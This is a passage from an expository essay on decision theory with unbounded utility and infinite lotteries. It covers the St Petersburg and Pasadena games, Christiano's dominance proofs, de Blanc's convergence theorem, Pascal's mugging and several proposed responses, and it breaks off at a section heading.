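Valuing every extra year of life as much as the last conflicts with the axioms when lotteries can have infinitely many possible outcomes.

### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, she gets 2ⁿ extra years, so the expected number of extra years is infinite.

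The game originally had money prizes, and in 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replied that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm to base 2, prizes of 2, 4 and 8 have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and the game is worth only as much as a guaranteed prize of 4. But prizes of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on have utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which makes the expected utility infinite again. Any utility function without an upper limit allows a game like this, because for every n some outcome has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and the game can offer that outcome with a chance of 1/2ⁿ.

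Expected utility can't distinguish better options from worse ones when it is infinite for both. A 1 percent chance of playing has the same infinite expected value as a 99 percent chance, although the second is plainly better. Adding a year to every prize doesn't change the expected value either. The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that someone with unbounded utility should probably assign some positive probability to encountering such a game whatever she does, so all her options have infinite expected utility.

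If an agent uses the universal prior and her utility function is computable and unbounded above, she must give some probability to a gamble with infinite expected utility. A short program can pick n with a chance of 1/2ⁿ and then search through the outcomes until it finds one worth at least 2ⁿ. The prior gives some weight to the hypothesis that this program determines what happens to her.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) argues that no outcome could be exactly as good as the game. A shortened game that gives nothing after n tosses is worth n years. The full game never gives less than the shortened one and sometimes gives more, so it is worth more than n years, whatever n is. But a player who already has something better than any finite number of years, such as eternal life, would be foolish to swap it for the game, which is certain to give a finite prize. The game is therefore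 better than every finite prize and worse than every infinite one, and no outcome lies in between. New kinds of infinite number don't help, because the same argument applies to whatever number we assign to the game.

### The Pasadena game

The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised a game whose expected value depends on the order in which we add it up. In their Pasadena game, the player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the payoff has size 2ⁿ/n, and it is a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. The first five payoffs are 2, −2, 2.67, −4 and 6.4. Multiplying each by its probability gives:

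1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ...

In this order, the sum approaches about 0.69. If we repeatedly take one gain and then two losses, we get 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + ..., which uses every term exactly once but approaches about 0.35. Other orders can give any total, because the gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity.

A lottery is only a set of outcomes with probabilities, so the order of the tosses gives no reason to favour 0.69. A wheel with infinitely many sectors could offer the same payoffs with the same chances, and its sectors needn't be in that order.

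### Which axioms require a limit

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow unbounded utility as long as each lottery has finitely many outcomes. The person who wants more years can rank all such lotteries by their expected number of years without violating the axioms. The forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* notes that the theorem doesn't prove she must rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes the same way, and treats that claim as a separate hypothesis.

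The conflict appears once the axioms apply to countable mixtures, which combine infinitely many lotteries. The St Petersburg game is better for her than one extra year, and one extra year is better than nothing. Continuity then requires some probability p at which a chance p of playing is exactly as good as one year for certain. A zero chance is worse than the certain year. If p is one in a million, the chance of playing is better than the year. The part of the game that ends within two million tosses is worth two million years, so a one-in-a-million chance of that part alone is worth two years, and the remaining prizes can't make the game worse. The same reasoning rules out every other positive p. She therefore violates continuity, as the missionary did by preferring any chance of a saved soul to comfort.

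This proof assumes that replacing some prizes with nothing never improves a lottery. With a stronger form of continuity, a proof needs neither that assumption nor infinite lotteries. This form requires that if every lottery in a sequence is at least as good as some outcome, the lottery the sequence approaches must be too. Suppose the first lottery gives a 1/2 chance of 2 years, the second a 1/4 chance of 4 years, the third a 1/8 chance of 8 years, and so on, with nothing otherwise. Each lottery is as good as one year. But the chance of winning anything approaches zero, so the sequence approaches nothing for certain, which is worse than one year. If utility had an upper limit, the expected utilities would approach zero too, and there would be no conflict.

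Savage's theory leads to the same limit. His first six axioms determine how an agent ranks acts with finitely many outcomes. The seventh extends the ranking to acts with infinitely many outcomes. It says that if act A is at least as good as every outcome act B might yield, then A is at least as good as B, and likewise with "at least as bad".

Let S be the St Petersburg game, and let T be the same game except that it pays 1 year instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads. Each game is better than any prize the other might pay, since the part that ends within n tosses is worth about n. By the seventh axiom, each is at least as good as the other, so they are equally good. But they differ only if the first toss lands heads, and then S pays more. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, an agent ignores the states in which two acts have the same outcome, so S must be strictly better. The axioms therefore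 contradict each other unless utility is bounded. An agent can keep unbounded utility by dropping the seventh axiom, but then expected utility is not guaranteed to rank acts with infinitely many outcomes correctly.

### A lottery that is better than itself

In 2022 Christiano published a proof that uses much less. It doesn't assume that utilities exist, that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries, or even that preferences are transitive. It shows that three conditions can't all hold:

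- Antisymmetry: A and B are never each better than the other.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, ..., in which X₁ is more than twice as good as some reference point X₀, and each later outcome is more than twice as good as the one before.
- Dominance: if we replace every component of a mixture with something better, the mixture gets better, even if it has infinitely many components.

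A later outcome is "more than twice as good" as an earlier one if an even chance of the later outcome, with X₀ otherwise, is better than the earlier outcome for certain. An even chance of X₁, with X₀ otherwise, is also better than X₀ for certain. For the person who wants more years, X₀ could be no extra years, and the outcomes after it could be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on.

Take a lottery L that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Now replace each outcome as follows:

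| Probability | Outcome in L | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ | Even chance of X₀ or X₁ |
| 1/4 | X₁ | Even chance of X₀ or X₂ |
| 1/8 | X₂ | Even chance of X₀ or X₃ |
| ... | ... | ... |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than L. But the new lottery gives X₁ with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on. It gives X₀ with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. These are the probabilities in L, so the new lottery is L, and L is better than itself, which violates antisymmetry.

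The proof regroups only probabilities, which are never negative and add up to one, so their order makes no difference, unlike the order of the terms in the Pasadena game. The proof doesn't use utilities, so allowing infinite ones doesn't weaken it.

The obvious response is to restrict dominance to finite mixtures, where it follows from independence. We could say, for example, that no two lotteries with infinite expected utility are comparable. Christiano finds this unsatisfying, because an agent facing such a lottery would then have no reason to want an extra dollar in every possible outcome. His second proof makes the response harder to accept because it uses a weaker principle than dominance. It requires only that a mixture is better than some fixed outcome if every component is better, and worse if every component is worse.

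This proof requires outcomes that are unboundedly bad as well as unboundedly good. To illustrate, we can compare an outcome worth 0 with a lottery whose outcomes have utilities 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. The proof itself again uses only preferences, not these numbers.

First, we can group the outcomes as (1, −3), (9, −27) and so on. In each pair the first outcome is twice as likely as the second. Given that the result is in the first pair, its expected value is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−3) = −1/3. For the second pair, it is −3. Every pair is worse than 0, so the whole lottery is too. If we instead leave the 1 on its own and group the rest as (−3, 9), (−27, 81) and so on, the first pair is worth 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 9 = 1 and the second is worth 9. Every component is now better than 0, so the lottery is also better than 0, which contradicts the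 first result.

His third version relies on indifference. Suppose the utilities are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities. Each pair in the first grouping is worth exactly 0. If a mixture of things exactly as good as 0 is also exactly as good as 0, the lottery is worth 0. In the second grouping, the lottery gives a 1/2 chance of 1 and otherwise a mixture of pairs worth 0, so it is better than 0.

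A reader objected that nobody should draw firm conclusions from the St Petersburg game, because almost every theory gives strange results there. The reader suggested that principles developed for finite lotteries may not apply to lotteries that are better than any of their possible outcomes. Christiano accepts that someone might learn to live without the first dominance principle, but he thinks a theory on which a mixture of good lotteries can fail to be good should no longer be called expected utility maximisation. They disagree about whether dominance would be compelling without the finite cases.

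### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Even lotteries with a single prize show reasons both for and against bounding utility. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10 to the power 50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

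Any theory of how good such lotteries are must be at least one of timid, reckless or intransitive, all of which are unattractive. A theory is timid if, in some cases, no increase in a prize can outweigh a slight reduction in its probability. It is reckless if, for any certain prize and any positive probability, however small, it ranks that chance of some huge finite prize above the certain one. It is intransitive if it ranks each lottery in some series above the one before, but doesn't rank the last above the first. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize always outweighs a slight reduction in its probability. A finite number of slight reductions leads from certainty to any positive probability, so if the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last lottery above the first and is therefore reckless.

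Under expected utility theory, recklessness is equivalent to utility having no upper limit, and timidity is equivalent to its having one. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness causes problems even without expected utility theory. If a theory is reckless, there is a prize x₁ so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some starting prize x₀, a prize x₂ so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁, and so on. Consider a gamble that gives each prize xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. It is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁, so the gamble is better than every prize it could pay. If a prospect that is better than every possible result of a second prospect must also be better than the second prospect, then the gamble is better than itself. A reckless theory is therefore incompatible with that principle. With weak further assumptions, a reckless agent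 will also prefer any chance of eternal life, however small, to any finite number of happy years.

Timid theories avoid these results but have costs of their own. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years are already close to the upper limit, and a coin toss decides between happiness and misery:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

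A timid agent may choose A, because one second of misery matters more to her than a vast number of happy years she hardly values.

Timidity can also make our choices depend on people in a distant galaxy whom we can't affect. Suppose n people live there with a small probability p. We can either create n people here with a probability less than a trillionth of p, or create a trillion times as many with probability p. The second option seems overwhelmingly better. But suppose the first option creates the new people only if the distant ones don't exist, and the second only if they do. Counting everyone, the first option slightly raises the probability that n people exist, while the second adds people to an already large population without making a large population more likely. For suitable numbers, a timid theory implies that the second option is no better.

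Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse any of the three features. Their argument makes it harder to treat Christiano's proofs as a simple argument for bounded utility, because bounded utility itself conflicts with judgements about gambles with only a few outcomes.

### Bets that are certain to lose

The philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utility will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, retell the argument with a coin that someone tosses until it lands tails. The bets pay as follows, in dollars, depending on which toss first lands tails:

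| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | 21 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 45 | 0.0625 |

The series continues in the same way, and bet 1 also loses a dollar if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. If the agent's utility is linear in dollars, each bet is worth taking, but an agent who takes them all loses a dollar whatever happens. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 3, the agent wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4.

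The expected gains of the separate bets add up to 2 dollars, but the expected gain of the whole set is −1. If she takes only the first three bets, she loses 1 if tails first comes on toss 1 or 2, wins 21 if it first comes on toss 3, and otherwise gets nothing, so her expected gain is 1.875. Each further bet moves the large prize to a later toss, where it is bigger but less likely. If she takes every bet, no toss has the large prize, which accounts for the 3-dollar difference.

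The forum post *Trust in Bayes* points out that the argument needs only prizes whose utility can grow without bound, not linear utility or an infinitely good outcome. A comment on the post adds that bounded utility prevents the mismatch between the separate expectations and the total. If no prize can be worth more than some fixed amount, a prize's contribution to expected utility shrinks to zero as its probability does, so its disappearance in the limit doesn't change the total.

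Arntzenius and colleagues think the bets show nothing wrong with unbounded utility. They compare the bets to a deal that God offers a man in purgatory: a day in hell now for two extra days in heaven afterwards. Each evening God offers the same deal again. Every acceptance improves the man's prospects, but if he always accepts, he spends eternity in hell. He would do well if he could commit to stopping after a million deals, but he can't bind his later choices. In their view, his ruin doesn't show that any single choice was irrational.

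If the agent instead chooses among all sets of McGee's bets at once, she can see that taking all of them is a bad idea. Taking only the first hundred is better, but taking the first hundred and one has an even higher expected value. No choice is best, as when the genie asked for a number, so it is hard to blame her merely for choosing an option she could have improved on.

Russell and Isaacs accept this point about McGee's bets but describe a loss that can't be excused this way. Lin values money linearly and has a ticket, A, for a St Petersburg game with prizes in dollars. A stranger offers her 100 dollars plus B, a ticket for a separate game of the same kind, in exchange for A. Travelling to make the swap costs only 50 dollars, so Lin sets out. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid only 16 dollars. A is worth more to her than the 116 dollars she would now get for it, so she keeps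 it and goes home 50 dollars poorer.

She would have done the same whatever B had paid, since every possible prize is finite. She could have stayed at home, and no other plan was certain to turn out better.

Lin can lose money even if she foresees her own choices. In a variant, the stranger will visit Lin, tell her how A turned out, and then offer her B in return for A and 100 dollars. She knows she will accept whatever the outcome, but at present she would rather lose 50 dollars and keep A than pay 100 dollars to swap it for B. So she pays 50 dollars to prevent the visit, although she could have kept A for free by listening to the stranger and refusing the offer.

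Lin prefers B given any result for A, and prefers A given any result for B. This violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, under which an agent should find one option at least as good as another if she would do so given each of a countable set of possibilities, one of which must be true. Savage's sure-thing principle has the same consequence for finite sets. People usually accept the finite version because those who violate it choose plans that are certain to turn out worse, pay to avoid information, and reject the advice of a better-informed friend who shares their values. Lin does all these things, and it is hard to see why having infinitely many possible answers should excuse her, since even someone looking out of a window has no finite list of what she might see.

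One defence compares Lin's earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each act rationally although the result is bad for both. Arntzenius and colleagues use this idea for some of their other puzzles. Russell and Isaacs reply that it would equally excuse people who violate the finite principle. Anyone who defends ordinary expected utility theory with arguments about plans that lead to certain losses therefore has a strong reason to reject Lin's preferences, while someone who has never accepted such arguments can ignore her journey.

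### Infinite value without endless growth

Russell and Isaacs restate the principle that Lin violates as a principle about lotteries, Countable Independence, which extends the independence axiom to countable mixtures. The principle that Lin violates doesn't forbid infinite value. Russell and Isaacs show that complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence exactly when they satisfy the ordinary independence axiom and a condition called Limitedness. Limitedness says that there is no infinite sequence of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline.

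In their example, Maggie finds a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. She compares lotteries by their chance of the aquarium, and uses their chance of the park only to break ties. The missionary could rank a saved soul above comfort in the same way. Both women violate continuity, but neither faces Lin's problem, because a chance can't exceed 1 and so they can't keep finding lotteries that are twice as good. If the missionary also valued each additional soul as much as the last, without limit, she would face it.

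Preferences of this kind have utilities that are sequences of bounded numbers. The agent compares options by the expected value of the first number, breaks ties by the expected value of the second, and so on. A sequence has a first number but can be infinitely long, so there is a highest rank of value and there can be infinitely many lower ones. Someone could care infinitely more about today than tomorrow, and infinitely more about tomorrow than the day after, but she couldn't care infinitely more about each day than about the day before.

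Russell and Isaacs call this result surprising and say they don't know what to think. McGee objected that if utility is bounded, a thousand years of utter happiness starting at some future date must be worth less than a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs agree that this preference is weird, and they find similar conclusions about saving large numbers of people from harm even more troubling.

### Adding up over people

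Limiting how good one life can be doesn't remove these problems for someone who cares about everyone, because the number of people may have no limit. The philosopher Zachary Goodsell proved in 2021 that three principles about whole populations conflict:

- Impartiality: only the number of people at each level of welfare matters, not who they are.
- Anteriority: two prospects are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing, and the same chances of each level of welfare if they exist, in both.
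- Stochastic dominance: a prospect is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

Anteriority resembles Harsanyi's condition that an observer should be indifferent whenever every member of the group is, but it also covers people who may never exist.

Two plans for settling an east town and a west town illustrate the conflict. Everyone who comes to exist will have an equally good life. Let N be a random number from the St Petersburg game, so it is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. The first plan gives each town N people. The second gives 2 people to one town, picked by an extra coin toss, and 2N people to the other.

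Under either plan, each town has a 1/2 chance of 2 people, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. The third person on the east town's list, for example, exists with probability 1/2 under both plans. By anteriority, the plans are equally good. But the first plan produces 2N people and the second produces 2N + 2. If extra good lives make the world better, then by impartiality and dominance the second plan is better.

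Giving the population's total welfare a bounded utility doesn't resolve this conflict. The second plan still always has two more people, so it has a higher expected utility, which violates anteriority. An argument for adding up people's welfare that relies on anteriority therefore can't apply to lotteries like these unless it gives up impartiality or dominance.

In 2023 Jeffrey Sanford Russell proved a related result using separability and compensation in place of anteriority and impartiality. Separability is the principle that the ranking of two prospects shouldn't depend on people the choice doesn't affect. Compensation is the principle that a large enough improvement far away can make up for making things worse nearby, and vice versa. Russell showed that these two principles conflict with stochastic dominance.

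In the example of the two towns, we can start with the first plan and change only the east town to match the second. The east town's chances of each size stay the same, and by separability we can ignore the west town, so the change makes things neither better nor worse. The same is true when we then change the west town. The second plan should therefore be no better than the first, yet it always has two more people living good lives. Average utilitarians, who care about the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, can avoid this conflict by rejecting separability. But then whether it is good to have a child today may depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

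## Ways of keeping or giving up unbounded utility

Someone who values extra years of life without limit can avoid the contradictions if she never has to rank a lottery like the St Petersburg game. Garrabrant argues that most of the trouble comes from combining unbounded utility with probabilities that fall too slowly. Suppose she has a 2/3ⁿ chance of living 2ⁿ extra years, for each whole number n from 1 up. The number of extra years has no upper limit, but the chances shrink faster than the prizes grow, and the expected number is 4.

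### Ranking fewer lotteries

She could decide to rank only lotteries with a finite expected number of years. A mixture of finitely many such lotteries also has a finite expectation. So does a lottery she revises after learning something she had given a positive probability. For example, if she learns something she thought had a 1 percent chance of being true, the expected 4 years can rise to at most 4/0.01 = 400. All four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms hold for these lotteries. But Christiano's proofs need countable mixtures of them that have infinite expectations, such as the St Petersburg game, and she doesn't rank those.

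Christiano objects that she then has no preferences about the St Petersburg game, even in a thought experiment, which is a much stronger position than thinking it unlikely. He also doubts a stricter version, on which every lottery has finitely many outcomes. If a child may grow up to face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many possible results, then her parents' decision about how to raise her has infinitely many possible outcomes.

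An agent's own beliefs may also fail to meet the restriction. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that this is so for anyone who wants the highest expected total value over all lives, at any time and place. He models the distant future as separate clusters of life, which the universe's accelerating expansion carries so far apart that no single disaster can end them all. In his model, each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out.

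In a simple case of this kind, each cluster has an equal chance of dying or becoming two in every period. If there is one cluster at the start, the expected number stays at 1, so the expected total over all periods is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. Life in the clusters might be happy or miserable on average, so the expected gains and losses are both infinite, and the expected value of the future is undefined. If this model has any positive probability, every option anyone ever has also has an undefined expected value.

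Wilkinson is less convinced by a quicker argument, that somebody might one day play the Pasadena game with moral value as the prize. Ruling out any particular amount of future value may be overconfident, but ruling out a particular *probability distribution* over amounts isn't necessarily so. A defender of the restriction can use this distinction, though it doesn't answer the argument from clusters.

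### De Blanc's theorem

Garrabrant thinks that a computable utility function has finite expectations under the universal prior only if it is bounded. This is essentially a theorem of de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. An agent faces an unknown environment, a function that takes a whole number (the agent's action) and returns another (the outcome). The agent has tried finitely many actions and knows their outcomes. The theorem has three conditions:

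- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Some program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities, given the number of a program that computes the function.
- The size of the agent's utility, ignoring its sign, is never less than some computable function that has no upper limit.

If all three conditions hold, no untried action has an expected utility that converges to a finite number. Every unbounded computable utility function meets the third condition, and bounded utility always has a finite expectation. So under the first two conditions, a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

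The proof finds hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink:

1. We number all programs and choose an untried action k. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the programs up to number n gives for input k.
2. No computable function F can stay above B. If one did, we could write a program that finds its own number m and outputs F(m), so B(m) would be at least F(m).
3. We turn each program that halts on k into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis fits the known results and, for any other action, returns the first outcome whose utility is at least as large in size as the program's output.
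4. By the second condition, we can compute a function q(n) such that each hypothesis built from the programs up to number n has a probability of at least 1/q(n).
5. By step 2, B(n) is at least q(n) for infinitely many n. Each time, some hypothesis has a utility of size at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/B(n), so it contributes at least 1 in size to the expectation. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

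None of these hypotheses involves chance, so the result doesn't depend on anyone offering the agent a St Petersburg game.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the theorem to agents that act and observe repeatedly and have a utility for each infinite sequence of observations. The utility function need not be computable. It is enough that a program can compute lower bounds on utility from the beginnings of some sequences, and that these bounds can exceed any number. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The result covers the person who wants extra years, even if her observations record only whether she is alive each year, because a record that ends with her death shows how long she lived.

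De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could care about something other than its observations, in which case the theorem doesn't apply, although a similar one might. It could have an uncomputable utility function, such as the length of the shortest program that generates its observations. That length is unbounded, but its expectation is finite under de Blanc's example prior, which gives program number i a weight of 2⁻ⁱ. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, or it could have a bounded utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest solution.

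An agent that considers fewer hypotheses assigns zero probability to some computable possibilities. The forum post *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* presents an agent with unbounded utility and finite expected utilities, but a reader replies that the post's author hand-picked the possible worlds. The theorem assumes that every computable function that fits the evidence is a hypothesis.

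### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for 5 dollars and promises to use magic powers to give happy lives to N people. The promise is almost certainly false, but N could be 3↑↑↑3, a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. This number is easy to describe, so the universal prior doesn't make the promise improbable enough to offset the size of N. If the description adds 200 bits to a hypothesis, the probability falls by a factor of about 10⁶⁰, which is tiny compared with N, so someone who values every life equally should apparently pay.

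Less fanciful choices have the same structure. Bostrom has estimated that a future civilisation could support 10⁵² lives. An act that raises the chance of such a future by one in 10³⁰ would add 10²² lives in expectation, more than any act that helps only people alive today could.

A leverage penalty lowers the probability of having such influence. The usual argument is that if N people exist, only a few can decide what happens to all the others, so the chance of being one of them is roughly 1/N. If the promise would otherwise have a probability of one in 10⁶⁰, the penalty reduces it to one in N × 10⁶⁰. Multiplying by N lives gives an expected gain of 10⁻⁶⁰ lives, which isn't worth 5 dollars.

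A more general version reduces each hypothesis's probability according to the gap between the best and worst results that any policy could achieve if it were true. If a gap of V divides the probability by 2ⱽ, the expected differences between policies add up to a finite number, because V/2ⱽ is at most 1/2 for every whole number V. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply because the penalty violates its second condition. Every hypothesis still has a positive probability, but no program can compute a lower bound for all these probabilities.

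Christiano objects that a penalty on influence doesn't apply to the size of the universe. If one decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there could also be 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations, all making similar decisions. None of them has unusual influence, so the penalty doesn't apply, but the total value at stake is just as large. The reader he was answering agreed that adding a penalty by hand was unattractive. He or she hoped that a better account of how agents find themselves in the world would make long St Petersburg games less likely than their short descriptions would make them, but had no such account.

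The penalty can also make an agent too hard to convince. Our choices might decide whether 10¹⁰⁰ people ever live, but a penalty of one in 10¹⁰⁰ would outweigh almost any evidence that they do.

### Comparing differences

Another response keeps the lotteries and the utilities but stops giving each option its own expected value. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares two options state by state, multiplies each difference by the probability of the state, and adds up the results. Colyvan illustrates it with the Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game:

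| Toss of first heads | Probability | St Petersburg | Petrograd | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 5 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 9 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 17 | 1/16 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |

The last column adds up to 1, so the Petrograd game is better by exactly one unit, even though both games have infinite expected value.

The method fails if the two games use different coins. Either game may then pay far more than the other, so the expected gains and losses are both infinite and the total is undefined. The theory also requires that the probabilities of the states not depend on which option the agent chooses. Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, describes a bettor whose friend will toss a coin biased in the bettor's favour if she makes a large bet, and a fair coin if she makes a small one. The large bet wins 2 with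 probability two-thirds and otherwise loses 2, so its expected utility is 2/3. The small bet wins or loses 1, so its expected utility is 0. The large bet has the higher expected utility, but relative expectation theory can't compare the two.

Meacham solves both problems by ordering each game's payoffs from lowest to highest and matching them by rank instead of by state. The lowest payoff, with probability 1/2, is 2 in the St Petersburg game and 3 in the Petrograd game. The next, with probability 1/4, is 4 in the first game and 5 in the second, and so on. The difference is always 1, whichever coins the games use. This method gives the same value to any two lotteries that have the same payoffs with the same probabilities, and it respects stochastic dominance.

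But it doesn't prevent Lin's wasted journey, because it still ranks a new St Petersburg ticket plus 100 dollars above her old ticket.

Comparing the differences in utility between actions doesn't generally help with de Blanc's theorem either. Each of his hypotheses with enormous utility has a variant in which only one particular action produces that utility. The same proof then applies to the difference between that action and another.

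### Averages over many plays

Relative expectation theory can't compare the Pasadena game with doing nothing, since the differences in payoff are just the game's own payoffs. In *Strong and weak expectations*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran values the game by its average payoff over many plays. A game has a weak expectation v if, for any margin, the chance that the average payoff lies within that margin of v approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. It has a strong expectation v if, with probability 1, the average converges to v.

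The Pasadena game has no strong expectation, but its weak expectation is about 0.69. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, give two conditions for a finite weak expectation. First, x times the chance of a gain or loss larger than x must approach zero as x grows. In the Pasadena game, the payoff on toss 10 has a size of 102.4, and the chance of a larger one is 1/1,024, so the product is 0.1. For toss n, the product is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. Second, the expected value calculated without gains or losses larger than x must approach a limit as x grows. For the Pasadena game, this amounts to adding the terms in the order of the tosses, which gives about 0.69.

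Over a long enough series of plays, someone who pays 0.80 per play will therefore almost certainly lose money, and someone who pays 0.60 will almost certainly gain. It is less clear why this should matter to someone who plays once. Alexander (*Expectations and choiceworthiness*, 2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

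The St Petersburg game fails both conditions. The payoff on toss n is 2ⁿ and the chance of a larger payoff is 1/2ⁿ, so the product is always 1. Vallentyne and Lauwers combine Easwaran's method with Colyvan's to rank more pairs of options, but accept that some pairs remain incomparable. Wilkinson argues that if the future is as uncertain as his model implies, many proposed extensions can't compare the options people actually face. He thinks a stronger extension may succeed, so people who add up value across all lives might not have to give up their view.

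### Dominance against an uncertain background

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes dropping expectations and counting an option as permissible unless another stochastically dominates it. This rules out the St Petersburg game if the Petrograd game is available, whether or not the two games use the same coin flips, since the Petrograd game is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some, such as 3. But the rule seems far too weak, since it doesn't require anyone to choose a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives over a 51 percent chance of saving 10.

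Tarsney answers that an agent who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much value there will be apart from her choice (the background value). Suppose she can either do nothing or take a gamble with equal chances of saving two lives and causing one death. Without the background value, neither option dominates. But for any given level of total value, measured in lives, the gamble lifts the world to that level if it succeeds and the background value is up to 2 below the level. It drops the world below that level if it fails and the background value is less than 1 above the level. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble dominates if the background value's probability density never varies by more than a factor of 2 within any range of 3 lives.

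In his main illustration, the agent is 95 percent sure that the background lies within 500 lives of its average, and the probabilities fall off exponentially on both sides of that average. The gamble again causes one death with probability 1/2, but it saves two lives with probability p and otherwise has no effect. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523, so dominance agrees almost exactly with expected value here.

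The two differ for tiny chances. Suppose she can give up one life's worth of value for a chance p of an enormous prize. For any level of value, the prize raises the probability of reaching that level by at most p times the probability that the world would otherwise fall short. With the same background, if p is below about 0.6 percent, there is always some level at which the certain loss lowers this probability by more than the prize raises it, however large the prize, so she may refuse the mugger.

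The threshold depends on how uncertain she is about the rest of the world. If the background is ten times as wide, the threshold drops to about 0.06 percent, and Tarsney thinks realistic uncertainty is much greater than in his illustration. So his theory may still require her to take some long shots. It also requires a background with tails that fall no faster than exponentially, or nearly so, and the tails of a normal distribution fall too fast. Someone who cares only about her own lifespan may have no suitable background, in which case dominance would give her little guidance about gambles on how long she lives.

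### Gaps in the ranking and larger numbers

An agent could also accept that lotteries with infinite expectations are incomparable, which means giving up both completeness and dominance. In Christiano's example, an agent faces a 1 percent chance of playing the St Petersburg game and a 99 percent chance of a billion years of torture. If all lotteries with infinite expectations are incomparable, the agent has no reason to prefer a 99 percent chance of the game and a 1 percent chance of the torture. A theory that treats fewer lotteries as incomparable could rank these two, but it would still violate dominance somewhere.

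Larger number systems can make some of these distinctions. The hyperreal numbers include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, and the surreal numbers form an even larger system. If eternal life has an infinite hyperreal utility ω, a 99 percent chance of it is worth 0.99ω and a 1 percent chance is worth 0.01ω, so the first is better. Eternal life with an extra treat could be worth ω + 1.

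But Christiano's first proof constructs a lottery that is better than itself by dominance, and no number in any system is greater than itself. A defender of hyperreal utilities could cut off the lottery after an infinite number of outcomes, H, so that replacing each outcome with an even chance of X₀ or the next one adds outcome H + 1 and no longer gives back the same lottery. The agent would then be evaluating a different lottery from the one in the proof, and its value would depend on an arbitrary choice of H. One reader of Christiano's post who favours hyperreals accepts that they don't solve the problem for lotteries, and recommends them only for comparing whole universes. Lexicographic utilities, like those of Maggie, who ranked the aquarium infinitely above the park, can avoid the contradiction, but not if they also represent a wish for ever more years that all count the same.

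### Ignoring tiny probabilities

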